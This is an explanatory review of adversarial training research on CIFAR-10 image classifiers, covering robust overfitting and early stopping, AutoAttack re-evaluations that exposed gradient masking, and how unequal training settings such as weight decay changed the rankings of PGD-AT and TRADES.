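Since the best epoch came so soon after a sudden cut in the learning rate, a gentler schedule might have avoided the problem. Rice and colleagues tried four on the ResNet-18:

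- a rate that fell by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs
- a straight-line decrease from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs
- a cyclic schedule that rose to 0.2 and then fell to zero over 200 epochs

Gentler learning rate schedules smoothed the curves, but the overfitting remained, and none matched the best score reached with the sudden cut in learning rate. With the cyclic schedule, the best checkpoint came near the end of training, so stopping early gained little. Stretching that schedule to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoints worse.

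Tuning the sudden cut in the learning rate helped slightly. The standard cut from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 gave a best score of 53.3%, and a deeper cut to 0.006 gave 54.0%. Moving the cut earlier, to between epochs 60 and 90, gave 52.6% to 53.1%. A starting rate of 0.5 lowered the best score to 49.0%, a larger change than any gain from tuning. These are all best scores on the test set, so the 0.7-point gain from the deeper cut may be partly luck. The five-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is too large to be luck, and it comes from the learning rate alone, since the loss and the network were the same.

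### Larger networks and double descent

Training a network for longer or making it larger can let it fit its training data more closely. As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises around the size at which the network can only just fit the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called "double descent". Researchers had used the second fall to explain why enormous networks overfit so little. If longer training worked like a larger network, it should have helped, and robust overfitting would be hard to understand.

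Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with 12 width factors between 1 and 20. The final networks showed double descent, with robust error falling again beyond a width factor of about 5. This turn came well before the networks were large enough to fit all the attacked training images, which is where the usual account of double descent places it. The best checkpoints kept improving as width increased.

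Robust accuracy still fell sharply between the best and final checkpoints at every width. Under PGD-10, it fell from 56.8% to 48.6% at width factor 10, and from 58.2% to 51.2% at 20, the largest that fitted on the available hardware. Doubling the width added 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and 2.6 at the final one, while early stopping added 7 points even on the widest network. Larger networks were more robust but longer training made them less so, so network size and training length cannot be treated as the same kind of added complexity. Double descent does not explain robust overfitting, and the paper offers no other cause.

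### Five remedies for overfitting

Besides early stopping, Rice and colleagues tried five other ways to limit overfitting in the pre-activation ResNet-18. They searched for a good strength for each method whose strength could be adjusted.

Two of the remedies penalise large weights. An ℓ₁ penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, while an ℓ₂ penalty adds the sum of their squares and amounts to weight decay. The ℓ₂ penalty is unrelated to an ℓ₂ limit on the attack. Two others alter the training images. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each image, and mixup blends two images and their labels. The fifth, semi-supervised training, adds new images. An ordinary classifier labels 500,000 unlabelled pictures from TinyImages, and each training batch is half CIFAR-10 and half these pictures.

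| Remedy | Robust accuracy at end | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Clean accuracy at best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 53.1% (chosen checkpoint) | 53.3% | 81.8% |
| ℓ₁ penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% | 84.6% |
| ℓ₂ penalty | 44.8% or 48.6% | 53.6% | 85.1% |
| Cutout, patches of 14 pixels | 51.2% | 53.3% | 83.6% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% | 81.0% |
| Semi-supervised training | 52.9% | 59.8% | 82.8% |

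No remedy did better at the end of training than early stopping alone. Weak penalties did not remove the overfitting, and penalties strong enough to remove it constrained the network so much that it did badly on both training and test images. Mixup prevented most of the decline in test accuracy, but accuracy fluctuated during training and was lower overall.

Combining a remedy with early stopping barely raised robust accuracy, except with semi-supervised training. The ℓ₂ penalty gained 0.3 points and mixup 0.4, both within sampling error. The ℓ₂ network also classified 85.1% of clean images correctly, 3.3 points more than the early-stopped baseline. Rice and colleagues don't discuss this difference, which may only reflect which epoch happened to be best, because clean accuracy keeps rising after the learning-rate cut. Still, it suggests that robust accuracy alone isn't enough to call the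 remedies useless.

The ℓ₂ row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about the final robust error. The main table gives 55.2%, or 44.8% accuracy, but repeats 55.2 where the difference between final and best error should be. The preprint's appendix gives an error of 51.4% but a difference of 8.8 points, which only fits 55.2%. But the text describes ℓ₂ as the better of the two penalties, which is true at the end of training only if the error was 51.4%. The best penalty strength is 0.005 in a figure caption and 0.05 in the text. The ICML version has the same faulty table entry and the same two strengths. Early stopping does better with either final figure, but the logs are a better starting point than the paper for reproducing the ℓ₂ result.

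Only semi-supervised training clearly improved on the baseline. Its best epoch reached 59.8% robust accuracy, 6.5 points above the baseline's best checkpoint. Even after training had settled, robust accuracy fluctuated within a range of almost ten points rather than declining steadily, and it averaged 52.9% at the end. That range far exceeds the test set's sampling error, so some checkpoints were much better than others, and held-out images could probably have identified a good one. Rice and colleagues did not report selecting a checkpoint this way, so the 59.8% is still a score chosen on the test set. The method also required ten times as many extra images as the CIFAR-10 training set contains and about twice the computation per epoch, so it is not a like-for-like improvement on PGD-AT.

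### How far "virtually all" is justified

Rice and colleagues claim in their abstract that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training. In the notes to their code, they drop the "virtually". They cite four methods for the claim but ran only one of them, TRADES. Neither the paper nor the folders of released logs contain an experiment with the other three, which are logit pairing, feature denoising and ME-Net.

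The result arguably extends beyond TRADES. TRADES had the best published score on CIFAR-10, so a baseline that matches it also beats every lower score published for the same threat model and a comparable attack. PGD-AT had therefore not really fallen behind the published CIFAR-10 results. The other methods may still add something. ME-Net, for example, might also gain from early stopping and overtake PGD-AT again, and only an experiment that stops both methods at their best epochs could rule that out. Of the four methods, only TRADES has had such a test.

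Feature denoising fits the claim worst. Its 3.2-point gain on ImageNet came from comparing two runs of equal length, one with denoising blocks and one without. Unequal stopping points therefore cannot explain the gain, although the two networks could have overfitted by different amounts. Rice and colleagues' ImageNet runs used a different network, a smaller perturbation limit and no denoising blocks, so they are not evidence for or against that gain. Logit pairing may have had little real gain left for early stopping to match after the refutations of 2018.

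## Stronger common attacks reorder the published results

Rice and colleagues compared PGD-AT with TRADES under PGD, the usual test at the time. A PGD score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a new defence can score higher than an old one either because it is more robust or because PGD works badly against it. To tell these cases apart, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than 50 published networks with one fixed set of stronger attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Several defences reported to have record scores were less robust than the 2017 baseline.

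### How a weak attack inflates a score

PGD fails when the gradient gives no useful information. This gradient masking can happen unintentionally, and in the simplest case it depends only on the size of the logits.

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the correct class a logit 2 higher than the wrong one. It then assigns the wrong class a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

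$$\nabla_x L = p_{\text{wrong}}\,\big(\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where z stands for the logits. Now multiply all the logits by 100. The new classifier gives every possible image the same label as the old one, so the two are exactly equally robust. But the gap between the logits is now 200, and the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Neural networks usually run in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero and the whole gradient with it. With a gradient of zero, PGD never leaves its random starting point, and the image counts as robust even if a change of one colour level would fool the network.

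Croce and Hein found almost exactly this in a published ResNet-18. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under an attack that used the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.2% under their full set of attacks. The gradient was zero for nearly every colour value, and dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD made the attack much more effective. The network's original evaluation used a suitable attack and reported 43.2%, but a less careful group could have published 79.7% as a major advance.

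An attack can also be weak because of its settings. The best step size for PGD varies between networks. If researchers tune the step size on a baseline and reuse it on their own defence, they may unknowingly give their defence an advantage.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to make the model misclassify it.

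The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and adds some momentum from the previous step. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best perturbation so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged, which gets it out of the cycles that can trap ordinary PGD.

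The second attack is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The rival is the wrong class with the highest logit, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −400/800, which is also −0.5, so the trick in the example above has no effect. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class at a time and tries all nine on CIFAR-10. Targeting can make a large difference. On one network, accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack with five restarts and 35.9% under the targeted one.

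The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and succeeds if that perturbation is within the limit. It uses the gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, and it often works where gradient masking defeats the cross-entropy attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so a network can't resist it merely by having useless ones. It changes random square patches of the image, using up to 5,000 queries, and keeps each change that moves the network's scores toward a misclassification.

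The mixture is necessary because most of these attacks fail badly on at least one network. One ResNet-110 had 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.0% under targeted APGD. On other networks, FAB and Square Attack each left accuracy well over 50 points higher than the best attack did. Targeted APGD was the most reliable, with a gap of at most 12 points.

Croce and Hein also compared the effects of step size and loss by averaging robust accuracy over 43 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, the average was 54.8% under the version of PGD that was most often strongest and 54.0% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the choice of loss, which few papers varied, rather than from the step size.

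AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network and dataset. The user supplies only the network, the images and the perturbation limit, so nobody can weaken the test by choosing poor settings, deliberately or by accident.

### Re-testing the published defences

Croce and Hein collected models from 35 papers, using the original networks where they could get them and retraining the rest with the released code. Of the 49 networks without random components, 48 scored lower under AutoAttack than in their original papers. Thirteen fell by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. The one exception's creators had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with much less computation. Some of the original figures came from part of the test set, which can explain a difference of about one point but not 30.

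The table shows a selection of the CIFAR-10 results. The perturbation limit is 8/255, except for TRADES, where it is 0.031.

| Defence | Network | Extra data | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training with unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Second method with unlabelled images | WideResNet-106-8 | Yes | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Pre-training | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 57.4% | 54.9% |
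| PGD-AT, stopped early | WideResNet-34-20 | No | 58% | 53.4% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | No | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Local linearisation | WideResNet-40-8 | No | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| PGD-AT, 2017 network | WideResNet-34-10 | No | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | WideResNet-28-10 | No | 66.9% | 26.9% |

Under AutoAttack, early-stopped PGD-AT ranked fourth of the 25 networks tested at 8/255, and first among those trained without extra data. By the published figures, it would have ranked sixth. Four of the five networks with higher published figures also used no extra data, and they scored between 26.9% and 36.6% under AutoAttack.

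Rice and colleagues had noted a slightly different rank on 10 April 2020, fifth overall and first among networks trained without extra data. The additional entry may have been MART, trained with extra data, which appears in the online table but not in the paper's. Croce and Hein (2020) kept adding networks to the online table on their code page, *AutoAttack*, until they began using the RobustBench leaderboard instead. Their last table has 44 entries, with early-stopped PGD-AT 17th and TRADES 19th. Nine of the 16 networks above PGD-AT used extra data.

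MART, for example, fell behind self-training under AutoAttack. Both used extra data and the same kind of network. MART's published accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 62.5% for self-training, but under AutoAttack MART scored 56.3% and self-training 59.5%.

The ranking supports Rice and colleagues' main claim, but it doesn't show that PGD-AT is better than TRADES. The two scores differ by 0.3 points, less than the sampling error of a single score, and the PGD-AT network was twice as wide. In Rice and colleagues' runs, doubling the width added 1.4 points at the best checkpoint. PGD-AT led by 1.7 points (57.0% to 55.3%) under the cross-entropy attack alone, but most of that lead disappeared under targeted APGD. The PGD comparison in the previous section may therefore have slightly favoured PGD-AT.

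Weak attacks also can't explain the original TRADES result. TRADES claimed a lead of 9.6 points over the 2017 network under 20-step PGD, and it still leads that network by 9.0 points under AutoAttack. The two released networks do differ in robustness, and the gap shrinks only when the baseline's training is stopped at a better point, which is the change Rice and colleagues made.

The stronger attack makes a far larger difference for ME-Net, one of the four advances that early stopping was supposed to match. ME-Net deletes pixels at random, so its predictions vary from run to run, and Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 runs at each step. The version with adversarial training fell from a published 52.8% to 26.3%, and the version without it from 40.8% to 18.2%. Croce and Hein used only 1,000 test images because the defence is slow, but both results are too far below the 2017 network's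 44.0% for sampling error to explain the gap, so ME-Net had no gain for early stopping to match.

The CIFAR-100 result for early-stopped PGD-AT is harder to interpret. Rice and colleagues reported 28.1% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18, but the released network scores 18.95% under AutoAttack. The cross-entropy attack alone gives 20.6%, which accounts for 7.5 of the 9.2 points lost, whereas on CIFAR-10 it accounted for only one. That 20.6% is close to the 21.4% they reported for the end of training, so the released file may hold a late checkpoint, although the notes to their code describe it as the best one. RobustBench ranks this network 38th on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard, which is probably a poor guide to what early stopping can do.

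### RayS, an attack that uses only labels

AutoAttack's creators had designed three of its four parts and helped design the fourth, Square Attack, so an independent check was useful. Chen and Gu (2020) provided one with RayS, a very different attack that uses only the network's predicted label, without gradients, logits or probabilities.

RayS treats each combination of "up" and "down" for the colour values as a direction, and looks for the direction that changes the label in the shortest distance. It starts with all the values going up and uses binary search to find the distance to the first label change. It then tries reversing the whole direction, then each half of it, then each quarter and so on, and keeps each reversal that shortens this distance. It can reject an unhelpful reversal with one query, because if the label is still correct at the current best distance, the new direction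 can't be better.

RayS compares distances to the decision boundary directly, which avoids a weakness of the cross-entropy loss used by PGD. That loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so two altered images can have the same loss even if one has a strong rival class and is nearly misclassified, while the other has its remaining probability spread over nine classes. The loss therefore doesn't indicate which image is the better place for PGD to continue.

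Chen and Gu tested five defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 0.031. The last column gives Croce and Hein's results for the same methods on the full test set.

| Defence | PGD, 20 steps | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.6% | 46.9% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 72.8% | 44.5% | 36.6% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 62.1% | 42.5% | 34.2% |
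| TRADES | 56.5% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| PGD-AT | 51.1% | 54.0% | 44.0% |

Under PGD, the three newer methods are well ahead of TRADES and PGD-AT. Under RayS, they lose 20 to 29 points and fall behind both, and AutoAttack separates the same two groups. The two studies may not have used the same PGD-AT network, since the 2017 network had a published score of 47.0% under 20-step PGD, but the gap between the groups is too large for this to matter.

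RayS is more useful for exposing false robustness than for measuring true robustness. It was weaker than PGD against TRADES and PGD-AT, as expected of an attack with so little information. Chen and Gu did not test early-stopped PGD-AT, so their ranking supports the older methods in general but does not confirm the result for Rice and colleagues' network.

### GAIRAT and the scale of the logits

Later methods had the same problem. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT, proposed that a network has limited capacity and should use it on the images where it matters most. During training, GAIRAT measures how easy each image is to attack and gives more weight to the easier ones, which presumably lie close to a class boundary. The paper reported higher robustness than standard adversarial training with no loss of clean accuracy.

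In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj and colleagues changed PGD only by multiplying the network's logits by 10 before computing the loss. This lowered the measured robust accuracy of a GAIRAT network trained only on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 44%. They report 46.7% for plain adversarial training, so by these figures GAIRAT, which had appeared more robust, is about three points worse.

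Multiplying the logits probably helped because GAIRAT's logits were too close together, whereas the earlier example needed smaller logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0.5, its closest rival 0.4, and the other eight classes 0.1 each. The cross-entropy gradient weights the wrong classes by their probabilities, so the closest rival gets only 14% of the weight, and most of the rest goes to raising classes that are unlikely to win. After multiplication by 10, the rival gets 72%. The DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so it avoids both this problem and the earlier one, where large logits stopped the attack.

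GAIRAT also scored 59% under AutoAttack, but that version was trained with extra data. Self-training with unlabelled images had already reached 59.5% in 2019, so the 59% is not good evidence that the reweighting helps.

### When TRADES looks too robust

TRADES has a milder version of the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), Li and colleagues trained networks with TRADES several times, using identical settings but different random seeds. Some of the networks had much higher accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images than under AutoAttack on test images. This gap alone is imperfect evidence of masking because the two figures come from different images. But Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, also did better than PGD on those networks, which should not happen if the gradients are informative. The weight β, the batch size and the learning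 rate all significantly affected how the problem appeared.

Early stopping usually selects the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so it could choose a checkpoint with masked gradients over a more robust one. Using a separate validation set keeps the choice from depending on chance success on the test images, but it doesn't correct for a weak attack.

The released TRADES network doesn't appear to be one of the unstable cases. Its accuracy was 59.4% under Square Attack and 55.3% under the cross-entropy attack, which is the normal order. Its 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore a reasonable estimate for that network, but a new TRADES run with other settings needs its own check.

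### RobustBench's rules

In October 2020, AutoAttack became the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that meet three conditions, each meant to exclude a common way of making attacks fail without making the network more robust:

- The gradients with respect to the image must not be zero in general. This rules out, for example, defences that round the input to a few coarse levels.
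- The network must give the same output every time it sees the same image, which excludes random defences such as ME-Net.
- Classifying an image must not involve solving an optimisation problem, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or expensive.

These conditions exclude some defences that might be useful. Croce and colleagues accept this because no standard attack works reliably on such defences, and they have said they will relax the rules if such an attack appears.

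The leaderboard fixes the attack limits at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ₂ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Each entry needs a public paper and a saved network, and the organisers test the network themselves. They can temporarily list a network based on its creators' own AutoAttack results, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the weights. The leaderboard also shows each network's architecture and whether its training used extra data, but it doesn't restrict these or any other training setting.

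RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence based on how it works. If such an attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard lists the lower figure as the best known robust accuracy.

### What a standard test can miss

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The clearest case so far of it overestimating robustness is a DenseNet-121 with a published accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of that fall after the gradient-based attacks had finished, so Croce and colleagues ran it again with 30 random starts instead of one. Accuracy dropped to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. At the time of their paper, this model was the only leaderboard entry with a warning.

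For networks trained in the usual way, the bound seems to be much tighter. The three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 were also tested by their creators with a further targeted attack alongside AutoAttack, which lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. This gives some support to comparisons between PGD-AT, TRADES and their close relatives, though the added attack is also gradient-based and could miss the same adversarial examples as AutoAttack.

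Another problem with a fixed test is that researchers know its four attacks in advance and may keep the ideas that happen to resist them. Similarly, people for years tested new attacks mainly on the released PGD-AT and TRADES networks, and Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have become specialised to those networks. On the public contest page for the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, the best attack beat the second-best by only 0.03 points.

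Even a correct leaderboard score does not show how much the defence reduced clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for including no ordinary networks as a reference, and adds them.

Finally, attacks with the same name can differ in strength. *AttackBench* (2024) found that papers on new attacks, much like papers on new defences, report improvements over their predecessors but use different settings and amounts of computation. AttackBench gives every attack the same maximum number of passes through the network and scores it by how close it comes to the best possible result. The tests also exposed programming faults that kept many attacks from finding better perturbations, or from running at all. Two papers that report accuracy under "PGD-20" may therefore have used attacks of different strength, particularly if they relied on different software.

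## Unequal training settings change which method wins

Early stopping explains why PGD-AT improved in 2020, but the published TRADES score already included most of that benefit, because the released TRADES code stopped training one epoch after its learning-rate cut. If the TRADES loss had a real advantage, PGD-AT should still have trailed once both methods stopped early. Pang and colleagues pointed this out in October 2020 and checked the released code to see what else differed between the two results.

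### Three differences besides the loss

The TRADES code and Rice and colleagues' version of PGD-AT differed in three settings, none of which is related to the loss.

| Setting | TRADES code | Rice and colleagues' PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Random start of the training attack | Gaussian noise | Uniform over the permitted range |
| Batch normalisation during the attack | Eval mode | Train mode |

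Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. The two values look almost the same, but the pull adds up over the roughly 390 updates in an epoch. Momentum, which carries most of each update over into the next, also multiplies it by about ten. At a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual momentum of 0.9, a weight that received no other updates would shrink by about 18% per epoch with the larger value and 7.5% with the smaller.

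Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network using their mean and variance. In train mode the network computes these from the current batch of images, and in eval mode it uses running averages from earlier batches. Adversarial training can use either mode while searching for perturbations.

Such differences were common. Pang and colleagues tabulated the CIFAR-10 training settings from 21 papers. Nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. The 0.0002 value probably spread from the 2017 code. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, initial learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs.

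Pang and colleagues trained PGD-AT networks, changing one setting at a time to measure its effect. By default, they used the same weight decay, batch size and batch-normalisation mode as Rice and colleagues, but trained for 110 epochs and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 105. They reported the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, so all the scores below include early stopping. They recommend tuning on a held-out set but don't mention using one to choose the checkpoint.

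### Weight decay

Weight decay had one of the largest effects. These are the results for PGD-AT on WideResNet-34-10, with all other settings at their defaults.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

According to the paper's abstract, a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. This is the PGD-10 gap between the top and bottom rows (56.60 − 49.45, or 7.15 points). The AutoAttack gap (52.19 − 46.43, or 5.8 points) is the better estimate of the change in robustness, and it is still larger than most of the differences between methods in this literature. Clean accuracy varies by less than 0.3 points, so someone tuning weight decay on clean images would have had no reason to prefer one value over another.

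A smaller weight decay also made the networks learn faster and overfit sooner, so they might have passed their best point before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100. Pang and colleagues checked this by cutting the rate just before overfitting began, at epochs 40 and 45 for the two smaller values. Those networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with a weight decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust, so timing explains at most part of the gap in robustness. Plots around a few test images suggested that the larger value keeps the decision boundary farther from the images.

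Rice and colleagues also tested weight decay and concluded that it added almost nothing to early stopping. But they tried only 0.0005, 0.005 and larger powers of ten, and the lowest of these turned out to work well. The two studies agree that going above 0.0005 gains little, but only Pang and colleagues measured how much worse results get below it.

The network released by Mądry and colleagues, also a WideResNet-34-10, was trained with a weight decay of 0.0002 and scores 44.0% under AutoAttack. The best PGD-AT checkpoint with the same weight decay scores 48.7%, and raising the weight decay to 0.0005 increases this to 52.2%. About 4.7 points of the improvement since 2017 therefore came with the choice of checkpoint, though the code and schedule also changed, and another 3.5 came from weight decay. With early stopping but the old weight decay, PGD-AT would still be more than four points behind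 the released TRADES network, which scores 53.1%.

### TRADES against PGD-AT

Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES with both values of weight decay. The table shows the WideResNet-34-10 results alongside those for PGD-AT, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They did not report a result for PGD-AT in eval mode with a weight decay of 0.0002.

| Method | Weight decay | Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
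|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 0.0002 | Train | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| PGD-AT | 0.0005 | Train | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| PGD-AT | 0.0005 | Eval | 87.38% | 51.93% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | Train | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | Eval | 85.17% | 51.54% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | Train | 84.04% | 53.83% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | Eval | 85.48% | 53.80% |

The answer to "which method is more robust?" depends on which two rows one compares.

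| Rows compared | AutoAttack, TRADES minus PGD-AT | Clean accuracy, TRADES minus PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.0002; TRADES eval, PGD-AT train | 51.54 − 48.72 = +2.82 | −0.97 |
| Both 0.0002, both train | 50.94 − 48.72 = +2.22 | −1.64 |
| TRADES 0.0002 eval, PGD-AT 0.0005 train | 51.54 − 52.19 = −0.65 | −0.90 |
| Both 0.0005, both train | 53.83 − 52.19 = +1.64 | −2.03 |
| Both 0.0005, both eval | 53.80 − 51.93 = +1.87 | −1.90 |
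| TRADES 0.0005 eval, PGD-AT 0.0002 train | 53.80 − 48.72 = +5.08 | −0.66 |

The third row uses the weight decay and batch-normalisation mode from each method's own code, as one would by downloading both programs and running them unchanged. PGD-AT comes out slightly ahead. When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads by about two points, whichever value is used. The last row shows what a group would find if it tuned the new method but left the baseline on its 2017 setting. The group could truthfully report a gain of five points, but about three of them would be due to weight decay.

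Rice and colleagues' comparison, which put PGD-AT 1.8 points ahead of TRADES under PGD-10, probably used mismatched training settings. The third row shows almost the same lead under that attack, 56.60% to 54.58%. When both methods use a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES leads by 0.8 points in train mode and 1.4 in eval mode.

Even in the fair comparisons, TRADES is not clearly better. At 0.0005 it gains 1.6 to 1.9 points under AutoAttack but loses 1.9 to 2.0 points on clean images, so the choice depends on how much one values each. Its lead is 1.0 to 1.3 points on the wider WideResNet-34-20 but only 0.3 to 0.5 on a ResNet-18, where it still loses about two points on clean images.

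Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the WideResNet-34-10 result. Five TRADES runs with different random seeds averaged 53.94% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Pang and colleagues report no repeat runs for PGD-AT, but its results would have to vary far more than that to explain the difference.

### How much did TRADES gain?

Pang and colleagues write that changing the weight decay alone raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by about 1% and its AutoAttack accuracy by about 4%. These figures match the results in their table for the WideResNet-34-20, where clean accuracy rises from 85.48% to 86.43% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.59% to 54.39%. The AutoAttack gain is smaller for the WideResNet-34-10. In eval mode, which the original code uses, it is 2.3 points at a perturbation limit of 8/255 (51.54% to 53.80%) and 2.8 points at TRADES' original limit of 0.031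 (51.85% to 54.64%).

The improvement over the network that Zhang and colleagues released is even smaller than 2.8 points. That network scores 53.08% under AutoAttack, 1.2 points more than the retrained version with the same weight decay, batch-normalisation mode and perturbation limit. The learning-rate schedule is a likely reason, since the original code cuts the rate at epoch 75 and a network with low weight decay overfits early. Five runs with the higher weight decay averaged 54.28% at the same perturbation limit, 1.2 points above the released network. This was still enough to put TRADES at the top of the AutoAttack table for networks trained without extra data.

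### Undersold baselines and undersold improvements

These results arguably add support for Rice and colleagues. PGD-AT had looked weak for three years partly because people kept comparing new methods with a PGD-AT network trained with poor settings. Better settings closed most of the gap without extra computation.

But the same evidence suggests that some newer methods were also better than they looked. TRADES had also been trained with the poor weight decay, and it regained its lead when trained with the better one. AutoAttack tables and leaderboards usually report results for the networks each group released, so a method trained with a bad setting keeps its lower score however strong the attack is. Of the 21 papers in the survey, 13 used a weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.0002. Pang and colleagues warned that ranking methods by their released code or checkpoints could hide real improvements,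 and urged others to retrain older defences with tuned settings.

The benefit of the higher weight decay depends on the method, so the old scores cannot be corrected by adding a fixed amount. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gained 3.5 points for PGD-AT and 2.3 to 2.9 for TRADES on the same network and in the same threat model. It gained only 1.4 points for FreeAT, which saves time by using each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights, and 1.1 for FastAT, which trains on one-step attacks. These two fast methods also trained for far fewer epochs, 24 and 15. Nobody had run the experiment for most of the other methods in the survey, and only retraining them under common settings could show which had been underrated.

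### The other settings

The next table shows how each accuracy changes when one PGD-AT setting differs from the default, again on WideResNet-34-10. Most of these results come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

| Change from the default | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam optimiser | −5.1 | −4.1 | −5.7 |
| AdamW optimiser | −5.4 | −6.3 | −6.4 |
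| Batch of 512, same learning rate | +0.2 | −6.4 | Not reported |
| Batch of 512, learning rate four times higher | +0.4 | −1.1 | Not reported |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Softplus activation | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Eval-mode batch normalisation | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Learning rate rising from zero over 10 epochs | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Attack stopped early | +2.2 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

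The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The default, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, applies one learning rate to all the weights, while Adam and AdamW adapt the step for each weight separately. Pang and colleagues tried only one initial learning rate per optimiser, 0.0001 for Adam and AdamW, so a poorly chosen rate may be part of the reason those two scored lower than SGD. Variants of SGD all scored within about half a point of each other.

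Batch size affects accuracy mainly when the learning rate isn't adjusted to match. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 images cuts the number of updates per epoch to a quarter and lowers PGD-10 accuracy by 6.4 points. Multiplying the learning rate by four recovers 5.3 of those points. Researchers who used a larger batch on faster hardware but kept the old learning rate could easily have mistaken this loss for a weakness of their method.

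Label smoothing trains the network towards a slightly uncertain answer, such as 80% for the correct class, with the rest shared among the other classes. Moderate smoothing raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points on both the ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet. Raising the smoothing from 0.2 to 0.4 on the WideResNet increased PGD-10 accuracy by another 0.3 points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3, so the further gain was less trustworthy. Smoothing can cause gradient masking, and Pang and colleagues advised its users to test carefully.

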